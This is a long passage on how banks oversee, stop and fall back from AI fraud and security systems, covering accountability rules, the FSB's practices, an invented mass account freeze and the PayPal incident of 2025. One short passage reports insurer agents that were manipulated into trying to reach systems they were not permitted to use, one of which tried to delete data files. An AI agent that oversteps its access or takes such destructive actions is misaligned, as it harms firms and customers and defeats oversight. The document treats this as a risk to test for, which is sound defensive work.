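### Whether oversight rules can do harm

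Many laws and policies require human oversight of automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. People often can't do the checking these policies require, but the promise of oversight can reassure the public and officials, who then accept a system that isn't good enough to use. A bank would make this mistake if it approved an unreliable agent because it expected an analyst to catch the agent's errors.

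Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and those who built it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A reviewer with 49 seconds per payment is in the same position, because if a thief empties an account, the record will show that the reviewer released the payment.

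Blame doesn't always fall on the employee. The PRA called the trader's input mistake the immediate cause of the Citigroup incident, but fined the firm for weak controls that the regulator had repeatedly warned it about. Even a large fine for the firm still doesn't protect an employee from dismissal.

There is also evidence that people can catch a computer's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a US child welfare hotline where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A software fault had miscalculated some scores, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about each family.

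That information probably explains much of the difference from the flight simulation, though the participants there also had accurate gauges and often ignored them. The hotline staff were also experienced, and deciding which calls to investigate was their ordinary work. A bank can reproduce some of these conditions by letting analysts see the original records and having them practice regularly. But it can't know from the design alone whether its reviewers will perform as well as the hotline staff did.

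Green proposes that public agencies show evidence that people can perform the required oversight before a policy relies on it. A bank that applied the same standard would count a reviewer as a safeguard only to the extent that its tests showed the reviewer could do the job.

### Tests of override

The bank can add test cases with known mistakes to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Software must intercept the reviewers' answers to these cases so that no test affects a real customer. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 87%.

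Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Planted errors carry the same risk, so the bank should use them rarely and tell reviewers afterwards which cases were tests. If one case in 200 contains a planted error, a reviewer who handles 80 cases a day would see 40 of them in about 100 working days. A team of 20 would see 40 in five days. The bank can therefore measure the team's performance quickly, but it should not judge individual reviewers until they have seen enough planted errors.

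Banks should measure the time to stop an AI from when it first goes wrong, rather than from when somebody notices. At Citigroup, the orders began to execute at 8:56 am, the trader noticed a problem at 9:07, and cancellation succeeded at 9:10 after several attempts. Noticing the problem took 11 of the 14 minutes. If an AI wrongly froze 2,000 accounts a minute for the same 14 minutes, at a cost of £40 per account, the bank would lose about £1.1 million. A faster stop button alone would save less than a quarter of that, because it could shorten only the last three minutes.

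The bank should run some of these tests at night and without warning, using a copy of the system. The person on duty should have to find the alert, work out what has happened and operate the real control.

The FSB suggests tracking how often people override AI and investigating staff who always approve its recommendations. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 isolations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 12 of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones, or about 20, for an override rate of 3.2%. Someone who rejected 32 proposals at random would have the same rate but would stop fewer than one wrong isolation on average.

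The bank therefore has to check later whether the agent or the reviewer was right. In this example, the reviewer prevents 12 wrong isolations but causes 20 missed ones, so the review is worthwhile only if a wrong isolation does at least about 1.7 times as much harm as a missed one. A very low reversal rate isn't proof of careless approval either, because a reliable agent makes few decisions that need reversing. The bank can plant errors to test whether a reviewer is careless or just has little to correct.

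Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that isn't possible. To give analysts similar practice, a bank could hide the AI's suggestion in one of every 20 cases until the analyst has decided. An analyst who handles 80 cases a day would then decide four without help.

These cases also give the bank a baseline for measuring automation bias. If analysts correctly judge 90% of difficult cases alone but only 70% of similar cases after wrong advice, the advice is misleading them. If their unaided score falls from year to year, they are losing skill. The bank would then need to give them more cases without AI, even though this slows the queue. It should also simulate unusual emergencies, because an analyst could work for years without seeing a payments server wrongly isolated.

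## Assigning accountability under supervisors' rules

A bank can test whether its engineers can stop an AI system, but someone still has to answer for the damage if they fail to stop it in time. Supervisors' rules cover who answers for an automated security decision and who must be able to stop it. Some of these rules are binding law, which a supervisor can enforce with a fine. Others are guidance on what the supervisor considers good practice. A bank may depart from guidance, but it should expect to explain why, and after a failure the supervisor may use the guidance to judge whether the bank acted reasonably.

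Binding law in the UK and the EU establishes fairly clearly who is accountable. It contains much less about who must be able to stop a security system, and banks depend mostly on guidance for that.

### Named managers in the UK

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must give named people responsibility for the main parts of its business, and the regulators approve each of them. Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. City AM's *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* explains that the named person remains legally accountable for outcomes in their area, however they arise. A manager therefore can't avoid responsibility for frozen accounts by saying that a model froze them.

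The regulator can penalise a senior manager for a bank's breach of the rules only if it shows that the manager was responsible for the area concerned and did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

The case of the British bank TSB shows how a manager can be held accountable when a supplier does the work. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers then had trouble reaching their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that the supplier running the new system was ready. No AI was involved, but a manager who accepts a vendor's word that a new fraud model is safe could face the same criticism.

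It can be unclear which manager is responsible for an AI system. The FCA and the PRA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms don't need a separate senior manager for AI. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reads the regime as already requiring designated senior managers for activities that involve AI. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, expects attention to fall on the chief operations function in many firms, because whoever holds it is normally responsible for technology. But if the head of payments sets a fraud model's thresholds, the chief operating officer signs the supplier's contract, and the chief risk officer's staff approve the model, each can claim that someone else decided to let the model freeze accounts without approval. The bank can prevent this by writing responsibility for that decision into one person's statement of responsibilities.

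The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, is guidance on the models themselves, for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA expects these banks to list their models, rank them by risk, have independent staff validate them, and give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that summarizes malware alerts as well as a fraud-scoring model. The definition fits an agent less well, because validating the model doesn't establish what the agent can do with its tools.

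The joint statement of May 2026 is also guidance. It encouraged automated defence at the speed of AI attacks, which makes the senior manager's position harder because the manager is still accountable if that defence cuts off customers. A manager could be criticised after a theft for automating too little, or after a wrongful freeze for automating too much, and in both cases would need a record of why the bank chose that level of autonomy.

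No UK rule designates a person who must be able to stop a bank's security AI, although trading rules require firms to have a kill function. Banks have an indirect duty instead. They must be able to keep their important business services within their impact tolerances, so they need some way to stop an AI system that could push a service beyond its tolerance. Each bank can choose the method and the person.

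### Boards, fraud models and customers in the EU

Article 5 of DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience, makes a bank's management body, usually its board, ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. The board must approve and oversee the arrangements for managing that risk, including the policy on technology suppliers, and its members must keep their knowledge of the subject up to date. National authorities can penalise individual board members for breaches where national law allows. Under Article 28, the bank remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it buys technology from a supplier.

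DORA comes closer than UK law to requiring a stop control, though the control is meant for attacks. Article 9 requires financial firms to design their network connections so that the firms can sever them instantly to prevent contagion. The article doesn't specify whether a person or software should decide to sever them. A bank could comply by using an agent that disconnects servers by itself. If the agent disconnected the wrong servers, DORA's general duties on continuity and recovery would apply.

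The EU's AI Act is more explicit about human control, but it hardly applies to bank security. Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems, which developers must design so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice automation bias, override outputs and interrupt operation with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

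Annex III of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but expressly excepts systems used to detect financial fraud. Another covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, such as data centres. Recital 55 states that components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. A recital guides courts in interpreting the law but creates no duty of its own.

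The model that blocks the £400 camera purchase is therefore not high-risk, and an agent that isolates infected computers usually is not either. The classification depends on what the system is for, so a bank can lose the exception by reusing a tool for another purpose. If it used a fraud score to help decide who gets a loan, the credit entry could apply. The Act also lists systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour at work, which might include software that looks for staff who steal data.

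There is a case for leaving security tools out, because fraud checks have to be completed within moments and a duty designed for loan applications would suit them badly. But the exception depends on a system's purpose, regardless of the harm it can do. Article 14 therefore applies to a model that helps a small lender assess a few hundred applicants a year, but not to a fraud model that wrongly freezes 28,000 accounts on payday.

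Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding, gives customers some protection. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by other law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Recital 71 mentions fraud monitoring as something that other law may authorise. If the decision is based on contract or consent, the person has a right to human intervention and can contest the decision.

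A shopper whose payment is refused but who can use another card probably hasn't been significantly affected, while someone who can't reach their wages for three days probably has. A bank can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by passing the decision through an employee. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a score from a fraud-detection supplier could count as an automated decision if the bank's staff nearly always follow it.

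The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits significant automated decisions more widely than EU law does, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Customers must still be able to learn about such a decision, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under both laws, the right belongs to each affected person and applies after the decision. It doesn't require anyone to be able to stop the whole automated system while it is still making bad decisions.

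### Model-risk guidance in North America and Singapore

The main US guidance relevant to banks' use of AI covers model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or that staff use wrongly. From 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to validate their models independently and have competent staff challenge them. In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The new version covers statistical models and established machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

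A US bank's fraud-scoring model can therefore have detailed official guidance while the agent that acts on its score has none, though the bank's general duty to operate safely and soundly still covers the agent. Detailed guidance would help most with agents, since banks have very little experience with them and decades of experience with scores.

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), took a broader approach in Guideline E-23, which was finalized in September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Federally regulated financial institutions should identify their models, rate them by risk and monitor them, including models they buy. The guideline expressly covers AI and machine learning. E-23 is also guidance, but OSFI would soon raise the matter with a bank that ignored it.

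The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025, covering generative AI and agents as well as older models. The guidelines would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk and have firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. A bank that dismantles its old rules engine should therefore give its fraud model a higher rating, because it then relies on the model more. According to the FSB, a consortium that the Singapore authority convened published a toolkit in March 2026 for putting such practices into effect.

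### The FSB's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board published the consultation version of its *Sound Practices* in June 2026 and the final report on 15 October. Both contain twelve non-binding practices. Four concern the organisation as a whole: strategy, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight concern individual AI systems, including initial risk assessment, data, explainability, testing, human oversight, cyber security and suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists all twelve and notes that smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need less.

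Under the June draft, the board sets limits on AI and makes senior managers accountable for keeping to them. Below the board, the draft describes the "three lines of defence" that many banks already use. The department that uses an AI system assesses its risks and controls, a separate risk function can check that assessment, and internal auditors can examine both. The draft also advises that the staff who design a system should not be the ones who monitor it after its release.

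The draft suggests that boards could prohibit some uses altogether, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Taken literally, this example would cause trouble, because card payments are surely critical and a bank can't approve 10 million of them a day by hand. A board that wants such a prohibition should name the specific actions it covers, such as wiping a payments server.

The draft addresses who must be able to stop an AI system by describing six forms of human oversight. Its examples come mostly from insurance, trading and customer service, so the last column applies each form to bank security.

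| Form of oversight | What people do | Possible use in bank security |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Wiping a server |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from an AI that monitors other systems | Investigating a sudden shift in fraud scores |
| Human-on-the-loop | Review periodically, or intervene when necessary | Checking isolations in which the model had low confidence |
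| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy a system has and set its limits | Listing the servers an agent may never isolate |
| Kill switch | Halt the system or reduce its powers | Making all account freezes wait for approval |
| Contestability | Hear appeals from those affected | Unblocking a customer who confirms a payment |

The draft leans towards human-in-command for agents because, as The Asian Banker explains, an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and can err at any of them, so people can't approve each one. For example, if an agent took 200 steps and each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 18%. The FSB accepts that another AI may have to do some of the monitoring, but the firm and its staff are still accountable.

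The draft adds specific controls for agents. Firms can give each agent its own identifier, so that they can trace which one acted, and require human approval for payments above a set value. They can also deny agents access to payment systems, so that an employee has to carry out any transaction an agent proposes. These controls were written for agents that move customers' money, but they should also apply to a security agent that can stop payments.

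The final report strengthened the advice on agents. It describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A bank might require approval before an agent isolates more than ten computers at once, or any computer that supports an important business service. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the final text keeps the draft's principle of matching oversight to the nature and risk of each use.

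The FSB also withdrew a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now says firms should recognise that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This correction is useful because an agent told to reduce fraud losses might freeze every account, which an employee would know not to do. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts. A bank's approval of an agent should therefore lapse when someone adds a tool, just as a new version of a model needs new tests.

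Some evidence supports this concern. DIGIT describes a case study in the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found this before release, so the case also supports the kind of testing the FSB recommends.

Industry groups mostly accepted the aims of the FSB's practices but worried about how supervisors would use them. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and other financial firms, warned in its response (GFMA (2026)) against letting the practices and case studies become prescriptive. The worry is reasonable, because the law firm Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects the practices to influence supervisors even though they aren't binding.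 A bank that chose a different control for good reasons might then have to justify departing from an example that the FSB meant only as an illustration.

Other responses suggest that large banks would accept most of what the practices require. JPMorganChase told the FSB that it was already building controls to trace agents' actions, limit their access and set boundaries beyond which an agent must refer a decision to someone else. A small bank that buys its agents from a vendor may find the same controls harder to obtain. Devin, an individual respondent, wanted the FSB to go further and ask for evidence about each important decision that relied on AI, including responses to cyber-attacks.

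Banks should also be careful about treating the practices as a complete guide to AI-assisted attacks. Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the June version to address the risks of frontier models, although some of the practices would help.

### A wrongful mass freeze

An invented case shows how these duties work together. A UK bank buys a fraud model that runs on the supplier's computers. At 7:00 am on payday, the supplier releases a faulty new version, and the bank's software starts freezing 2,000 genuine accounts a minute. The fraud manager on duty stops it at 7:14. By then, 28,000 genuine customers can't use their accounts. In those 14 minutes, the software also correctly freezes 84 accounts that thieves had taken over.

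The supplier caused the error, but the bank had decided to let the model freeze accounts without approval. The fraud manager must now decide what to do with the frozen accounts. Checking them all at six minutes each would take about 2,800 hours, or 350 eight-hour shifts. Unfreezing them all at once would let the thieves back into 84 accounts, and if they took £500 from each, the loss would be £42,000. That is only £1.50 for each genuine customer who regains access, so the manager should unfreeze the accounts together, and could delay large payments out of them for an hour to reduce the theft. The bank needs to have already given the manager authority to accept such a loss, or customers will have to wait until a director is available.

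The bank also needs records of what happened. The FSB's draft recommends documenting who is accountable for each AI system, what it depends on and how it performed in tests, with more detailed logs for generative AI and agents. In this case, the bank should be able to show which version of the model produced each score, which threshold applied, when the first alert reached the manager and when the freezes stopped. Only the supplier holds some of that information. The FSB suggests that where a supplier controls the settings or the ability to return to an older version, the contract should oblige it to provide information promptly. The bank needs to have this clause in place before a freeze happens.

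UK banks must be open with their regulators and tell them about serious problems. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, they must also notify the FCA of a major operational or security incident without undue delay, even if staff are still repairing the damage, and tell customers if the incident may affect their financial interests. Under the same regulations, a bank that blocks a customer's card or other means of payment must explain why, unless that would compromise security or break the law, and must lift the block once the reason for it has gone.

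Other jurisdictions set firmer deadlines. Under DORA, an EU bank must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. US banks have 36 hours after they determine that a serious enough computer incident has occurred. These duties apply whether or not an attacker was involved, so a defensive mistake can trigger them.

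Customers seek compensation from the bank because they have no contract with the model's supplier. Anyone dissatisfied with the bank's answer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms and can award money for distress as well as losses. At £40 per customer, compensation for the freeze comes to £1.12 million. If the supplier's contract limits its liability to a year's fees of £600,000, the bank bears at least £520,000 even though the supplier made the mistake. Lawyers on both sides may then argue about whether the bank should have capped the rate of freezes, since a cap of 20 a minute would have limited the damage to 280 accounts.

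The bank and its senior manager answer to the supervisor. The supplier does so only if it is a critical third party, and then only for the resilience of its own services. The manager doesn't have to prove that the model was faultless, but would be in a much better position with records showing why the bank allowed automatic freezes, what limits it set on them, and the results of a recent test in which staff stopped the system at night. The same records would help the supervisor's case if the supplier had told the bank about the new version a week earlier and nobody had tested it.

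If the freezes were significant automated decisions, an EU bank might also face up to 28,000 people with a right to human intervention under Article 22 on the same morning. In practice, the bank could honour that right only by reversing the freezes together and then having staff deal with the customers who needed more help.

### The dispute over new rules

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the UK's financial authorities, criticised them for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It thought this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests, and wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers as critical third parties by the end of the year. It also asked the FCA to explain how much assurance senior managers need before they can rely on AI.

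The Bank of England rejected the criticism. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, called its regulatory approach "technology-agnostic", meaning the same rules apply whatever tools a firm uses. She argued that this lets rules keep up with the technology, and she listed the Bank's work on AI since 2022. In April, the evidence suggested that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that threatened the whole system. She accepted that the risks might grow quickly, and the Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

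The FCA takes a similar position. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the committee that the FCA did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP. Addleshaw Goddard found that the regulators agreed that existing rules on senior managers, model risk, operational resilience, suppliers and the treatment of consumers already cover AI, but acknowledged that firms need more clarity about how to apply them. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms' experiments with AI.

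The authorities can cite industry support in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), which reported that respondents to a discussion paper thought existing governance structures, including the senior managers regime, were sufficient for AI. This evidence is weaker now because the discussion paper came out in October 2022, when banks were thinking mainly about models that produce scores. Firms also have an obvious interest in avoiding new rules. By January 2026, lawyers were calling on the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failures, according to *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026).

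Flexible rules have an advantage in a field that changes this quickly. The FSB's advice to treat agents as synthetic employees lasted about four months. If a regulator had made it binding law in June, banks might have spent the autumn building staff procedures that the FSB no longer thought suitable for software. Existing rules can also carry severe penalties. The regulators fined Citigroup heavily for weak controls, even though no rule had been written specifically for the screen that its trader misread.

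But those fines came two years after the error. Accountability after a failure gives a bank reason to limit its own losses, but less reason to limit losses that fall on others. A senior manager can show that joining a popular security supplier was a reasonable step for one bank, even if ten banks doing the same makes a joint failure more likely. The "reasonable steps" standard is also hard to apply before there are cases to learn from. City AM makes this point about AI agents, which act across several systems faster than any oversight team can follow.

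The committee has received part of what it asked for, as the Treasury has since designated nine critical third parties and the Bank is adding AI scenarios to its tests of the financial sector. The authorities have the better argument on accountability, since a special AI manager would mostly give the other managers someone else to blame. Their case is weaker on the power to stop a system. A trading firm must have a kill function because a faulty program can harm a whole market within minutes, and a security agent at a large bank could now harm payments as quickly. A short rule could require each bank to name who can stop such an agent at any hour and to show by testing how long it takes. The rule would work for any kind of AI, so it would stay current as the technology changed.

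## Rehearsing the loss of an AI security system

When a bank loses its fraud model, it can approve every payment (fail open), refuse every payment (fail closed) or apply simple rules. The right choice depends on the service, so managers should decide in advance for each one, and staff should practise carrying out the decision.

### Open, closed or simple rules

The bank in the earlier example handles 10 million payments a day, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. If each fraud costs £400, approving everything would lose £800,000 a day. Refusing everything would cost about £100 million a day, at £10 for each genuine payment. For card payments, failing open is therefore far cheaper unless fraud rises about 125-fold. Thieves will exploit the gap once they notice it, so the bank should keep a few firm limits, such as on the number of payments from one card in an hour. If the bank's systems don't respond,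 the card network can usually approve payments for it, within limits the bank set beforehand.

Large transfers between companies or banks are fewer, and the bank often can't get the money back. Suppose that holding a £5 million transfer while someone phones the customer costs £2,000. The hold is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about one in 2,500. The chance is probably lower than that for a transfer to a supplier the customer has paid every month for years, but it may not be for a first payment to a new account. The bank could therefore release payments whose account details match past ones and hold the rest. Holding payments gets more expensive towards the end of the day, because UK banks must be able to make critical payments on their intended date even during severe disruption.

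Staff access needs a different fallback. When the AI that scores logins stops, refusing all logins would lock out the engineers who could repair it, while accepting them all could let in a thief with a stolen password. The bank can keep the other checks, such as a password and a physical security key, and temporarily suspend the most powerful accounts. A few emergency accounts, which two people must open together, would let engineers continue the repair.

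Whichever choice the bank makes, the software must detect when to apply it. Amazon's support desk locked out customers in October 2025 because its bypass didn't cover invalid responses. A fraud score of 7 on a scale from 0 to 1 should trigger the fallback, just as a missing score does.

### PayPal and the German banks, August 2025

PayPal collects money for many online purchases by direct debit, withdrawing it from the customer's bank account after the sale. It normally filters out fraudulent debits before sending the rest to the banks. In late August 2025 that filter apparently failed, and German banks blocked PayPal's debits.

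Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, a Reuters account of a report in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reports that banks noticed millions of suspicious debits and halted payments on Monday 25 August. According to the newspaper's information, cited in stol.it's *Panne bei PayPal*, PayPal's filter had apparently failed completely or largely at the end of the previous week.

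PayPal publicly acknowledged only a temporary service interruption that affected "certain transactions". Particle.news' *PayPal Credits Affected German Users €10 as Banks Flag Suspicious Debits* says the company later blamed an error in a system update on 23 and 24 August. That would fit the reported timing, but the article is an automated news summary and therefore weak evidence. None of the accounts establishes whether the filter used AI.

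The usual figure for the blocked payments, more than €10 billion, also comes from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which did not name its sources. An anonymous banker gave Reuters a much wider range, from hundreds of millions to billions of euros, according to The Paypers' *German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud reports* (2025). *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, describes the incident without naming PayPal. It repeats the €10 billion figure, but as the value of the unchecked debits that reached the banks. KPMG cites no source and uses the case to advertise its services.

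Even if the total is right, it doesn't measure fraud, because banks blocked genuine purchases too. It is also a poor guide to the number of customers affected. KPMG reports single debits of several hundred million euros, and 30 debits of €300 million each would account for €9 billion.

PayPal's own accounts give a firmer but narrower figure, which excludes losses that fell on merchants and banks. In PayPal's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its chief financial officer said the August disruption, mainly in Germany, took 1.5 percentage points off growth in the company's transaction margin, a measure of its profit on payments, mainly because of money set aside for losses. Based on PayPal's forecast for the year, that is very roughly $50 million.

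The incident's duration depends on whether one measures the filter fault, which lasted a weekend, or the disruption it caused, which lasted most of the following week. According to KPMG, the filter was off from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours. The German savings banks said that their payments to and from PayPal had been running normally since Tuesday morning. But customers reported that banks rejected debits PayPal attempted between 25 and 27 August, according to heise online's *Paypal problems still not over*. Some companies were still not accepting PayPal transactions the following Friday, according to heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*.

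PayPal's filter had in effect let bad debits through, and some banks responded by blocking good and bad PayPal debits alike. KPMG explains why they had few ways to respond more selectively. Banks' fraud systems mainly look for payments that are unusual for one customer, so they were poorly suited to detecting a mass of bad debits from one large sender. Many banks also process alerts in batches on working days, and nobody checks them over the weekend. When staff did see the problem, they could not quickly separate good debits from bad because they had relied on PayPal to do that.

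Not every bank blocked all PayPal debits. The Association of German Banks said its members had responded in various ways, according to Meyer in The Register. A blanket block protects a bank's customers at once, but much of the harm falls on merchants, who wait for their money. Blocking the smaller debits may also have been unnecessary, since customers can reclaim a European direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason. A bank could have held only very large debits and those charged to customers who had never used PayPal. To do that on a Monday morning, it would have needed the rule ready, along with an alarm for sudden changes in the number or size of debits from any one sender.

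### A day with simple rules

A bank that loses its AI system can fall back on simple rules, but these usually flag more payments than people can review. Suppose the bank with 10 million daily payments switches to rules that flag 3% of them, or 300,000. These include 1,200 of the day's 2,000 frauds, worth £480,000. The bank's 150 reviewers each clear 80 cases a day, so they clear 12,000, or 4% of the flagged payments. At the end of the first day, 288,000 cases would still be waiting, which is another 24 days of work.

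Reviewing only the largest payments makes better use of reviewers' time. Suppose the largest 12,000 contain only 100 of the frauds, but these account for half the flagged fraud by value, or £240,000. The table compares the bank's options, assuming that reviewers are always right and that a short delay costs nothing.

| What the bank does with the 300,000 | Fraud losses in a day | Cost to genuine customers | Total |
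|---|---|---|---|
| Approve them all | £800,000 | None | £800,000 |
| Refuse them all | £320,000 | £2.99m | £3.31m |
| Review 12,000 at random, approve the rest | £781,000 | None | £781,000 |
| Review the largest 12,000, approve the rest | £560,000 | None | £560,000 |
| Review the largest 12,000, ask the other customers to confirm in the app | £368,000 | £143,000 | £511,000 |

The last row assumes that a request to confirm stops 80% of the remaining flagged fraud and costs 50p for each genuine customer, mostly because some give up. Asking customers to confirm is the cheapest option only if that cost stays below about 67p and the app still works. For comparison, the AI model's missed frauds and wrongful refusals cost about £180,000 a day when it was working properly.

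The bank reviews only the largest payments and approves the rest, so it lets through 1,100 smaller thefts that its rules had flagged, averaging £218 each. The bank may be able to absorb this loss, but £218 may be more than a customer can afford to lose just before the rent is due. Thieves who discover the cut-off can also steal amounts just below it. If the smaller flagged frauds grew about 12-fold, refusing those payments would become cheaper than approving them. The bank should set the trigger for that switch in advance and vary the cut-off from day to day.

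Reviewers can help only with payments that can wait, such as transfers. Card payments need an automatic answer or a quick confirmation in the app. The bank won't know which 12,000 payments are the largest until the day is over, so it has to estimate a cut-off amount from past days and raise it if the queue grows.

Staff may hesitate to put large payments first if this seems unfair to other customers. The Bank of England said in a 2026 speech that a 2024 stress test had raised this issue. The Bank worked with the FCA to clarify that the duty to treat customers fairly should not stop firms from prioritising payments to protect financial stability. This clarification supports sending a large transfer that other banks depend on before a small one, but it is weaker support for checking a rich customer's payments for fraud while leaving a poorer customer's unchecked.

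### Tolerances for wrong decisions

Suppose the bank's impact tolerance for payments is two hours without service. At 10 million payments a day, a two-hour outage would stop about 833,000 payments. A faulty model that wrongly refuses 2% of payments for a week would block about 1.4 million without counting towards the tolerance, because the service never stops. UK rules require an impact tolerance to include a length of time, but a bank can add other measures. It could set a limit of 100,000 genuine payments refused in a day, which the faulty model would reach after about 12 hours. It could also limit the money lost to missed fraud.

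These limits are useful only if the bank can count its errors quickly. Reviewing a sample of blocked payments reveals wrongful refusals but not missed frauds. To detect missed frauds quickly, the bank can send imitation frauds between accounts it controls and check whether the live system stops them.

Suppose a bank sends its AI model 50 imitation frauds an hour, the model normally stops 90% of them, and staff investigate whenever it stops fewer than 38. A model working normally would cause a false alarm about once in 1,000 hours, or roughly every six weeks. If the model began to miss half of the imitation frauds, staff would almost certainly know within an hour. If its success rate fell only to 70%, they would have about a 78% chance of detecting the change within one hour and 95% within two. The same test would reveal a filter that stopped working over a weekend, if the alarm reached someone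 on duty.

Imitation frauds resemble frauds the bank already knows about, so they won't show whether the model misses a new kind. The bank can also run its simple rules in the background and compare their decisions with the model's. Neither is always right, but if they normally disagree about 3% of payments and this rises to 8% within an hour, the model, the rules or customers' behaviour has changed.

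### An exercise without the AI, the supplier or the phones

A bank's plan for losing an AI system may rely on staff phoning the supplier and discussing the problem on the bank's chat service. Phone and chat may both be unavailable if they use the same cloud or staff login as the AI system. The following exercise cuts off both at once. It runs on a copy of the bank's systems, and the staff on duty don't know the date beforehand.

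| Time | What the organisers do | What staff have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 am | Make the fraud model miss half of the imitation frauds | Whether the model is wrong, and who may switch to simple rules |
| 6:00 am | Announce that the supplier has suspended its service for all clients | Whether each service should fail open, fail closed or use rules |
| 6:10 am | Disable the staff login, email, chat and internet phones | How to reach colleagues and check who they are |
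| 8:00 am | Have another bank report suspicious payments from this one | Whether to stop sending, and what to tell other banks |
| 3:00 pm | Leave hundreds of large payments waiting near the deadline | Which payments to send first |
| 4:00 pm | Announce that the supplier has repaired its service | What evidence to require before reconnecting |

The supplier's suspension needn't have a technical cause. *When machines attack*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, warns that a single provider's disruption or policy decision can cascade across firms. Organisers could therefore attribute the suspension to a government order, like the one that ended access to Fable 5, and tell staff that nobody knows how long the suspension will last.

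At 6:10, staff need phone numbers on paper and a few phones that work without the bank's login. They also need a way to identify each other, because an attacker who caused the outage could call the duty manager and pretend to be an engineer. An agreed code or a call back to a number on the printed list would help. Organisers should also take one or two key people out of the exercise, so the plan can't depend on the only engineer who remembers the old rules.

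A capable employee may still hesitate to act. The Bank of England speech describes staff who knew exactly what to do in a crisis but did not do it because they feared blame. The exercise can test this by giving the duty manager authority to fail open, then having an actor phone as a senior executive and object.

### Disconnecting and reconnecting

When another bank reports suspicious payments, staff should consider partial measures before cutting every link. They could stop sharing files and close direct network connections with the other bank, since malware might spread through these, but keep exchanging payments through the central payment system. They could also hold only payments above a certain size or to new accounts. Stopping all outgoing payments may protect other banks from theft but leave them short of money they were expecting.

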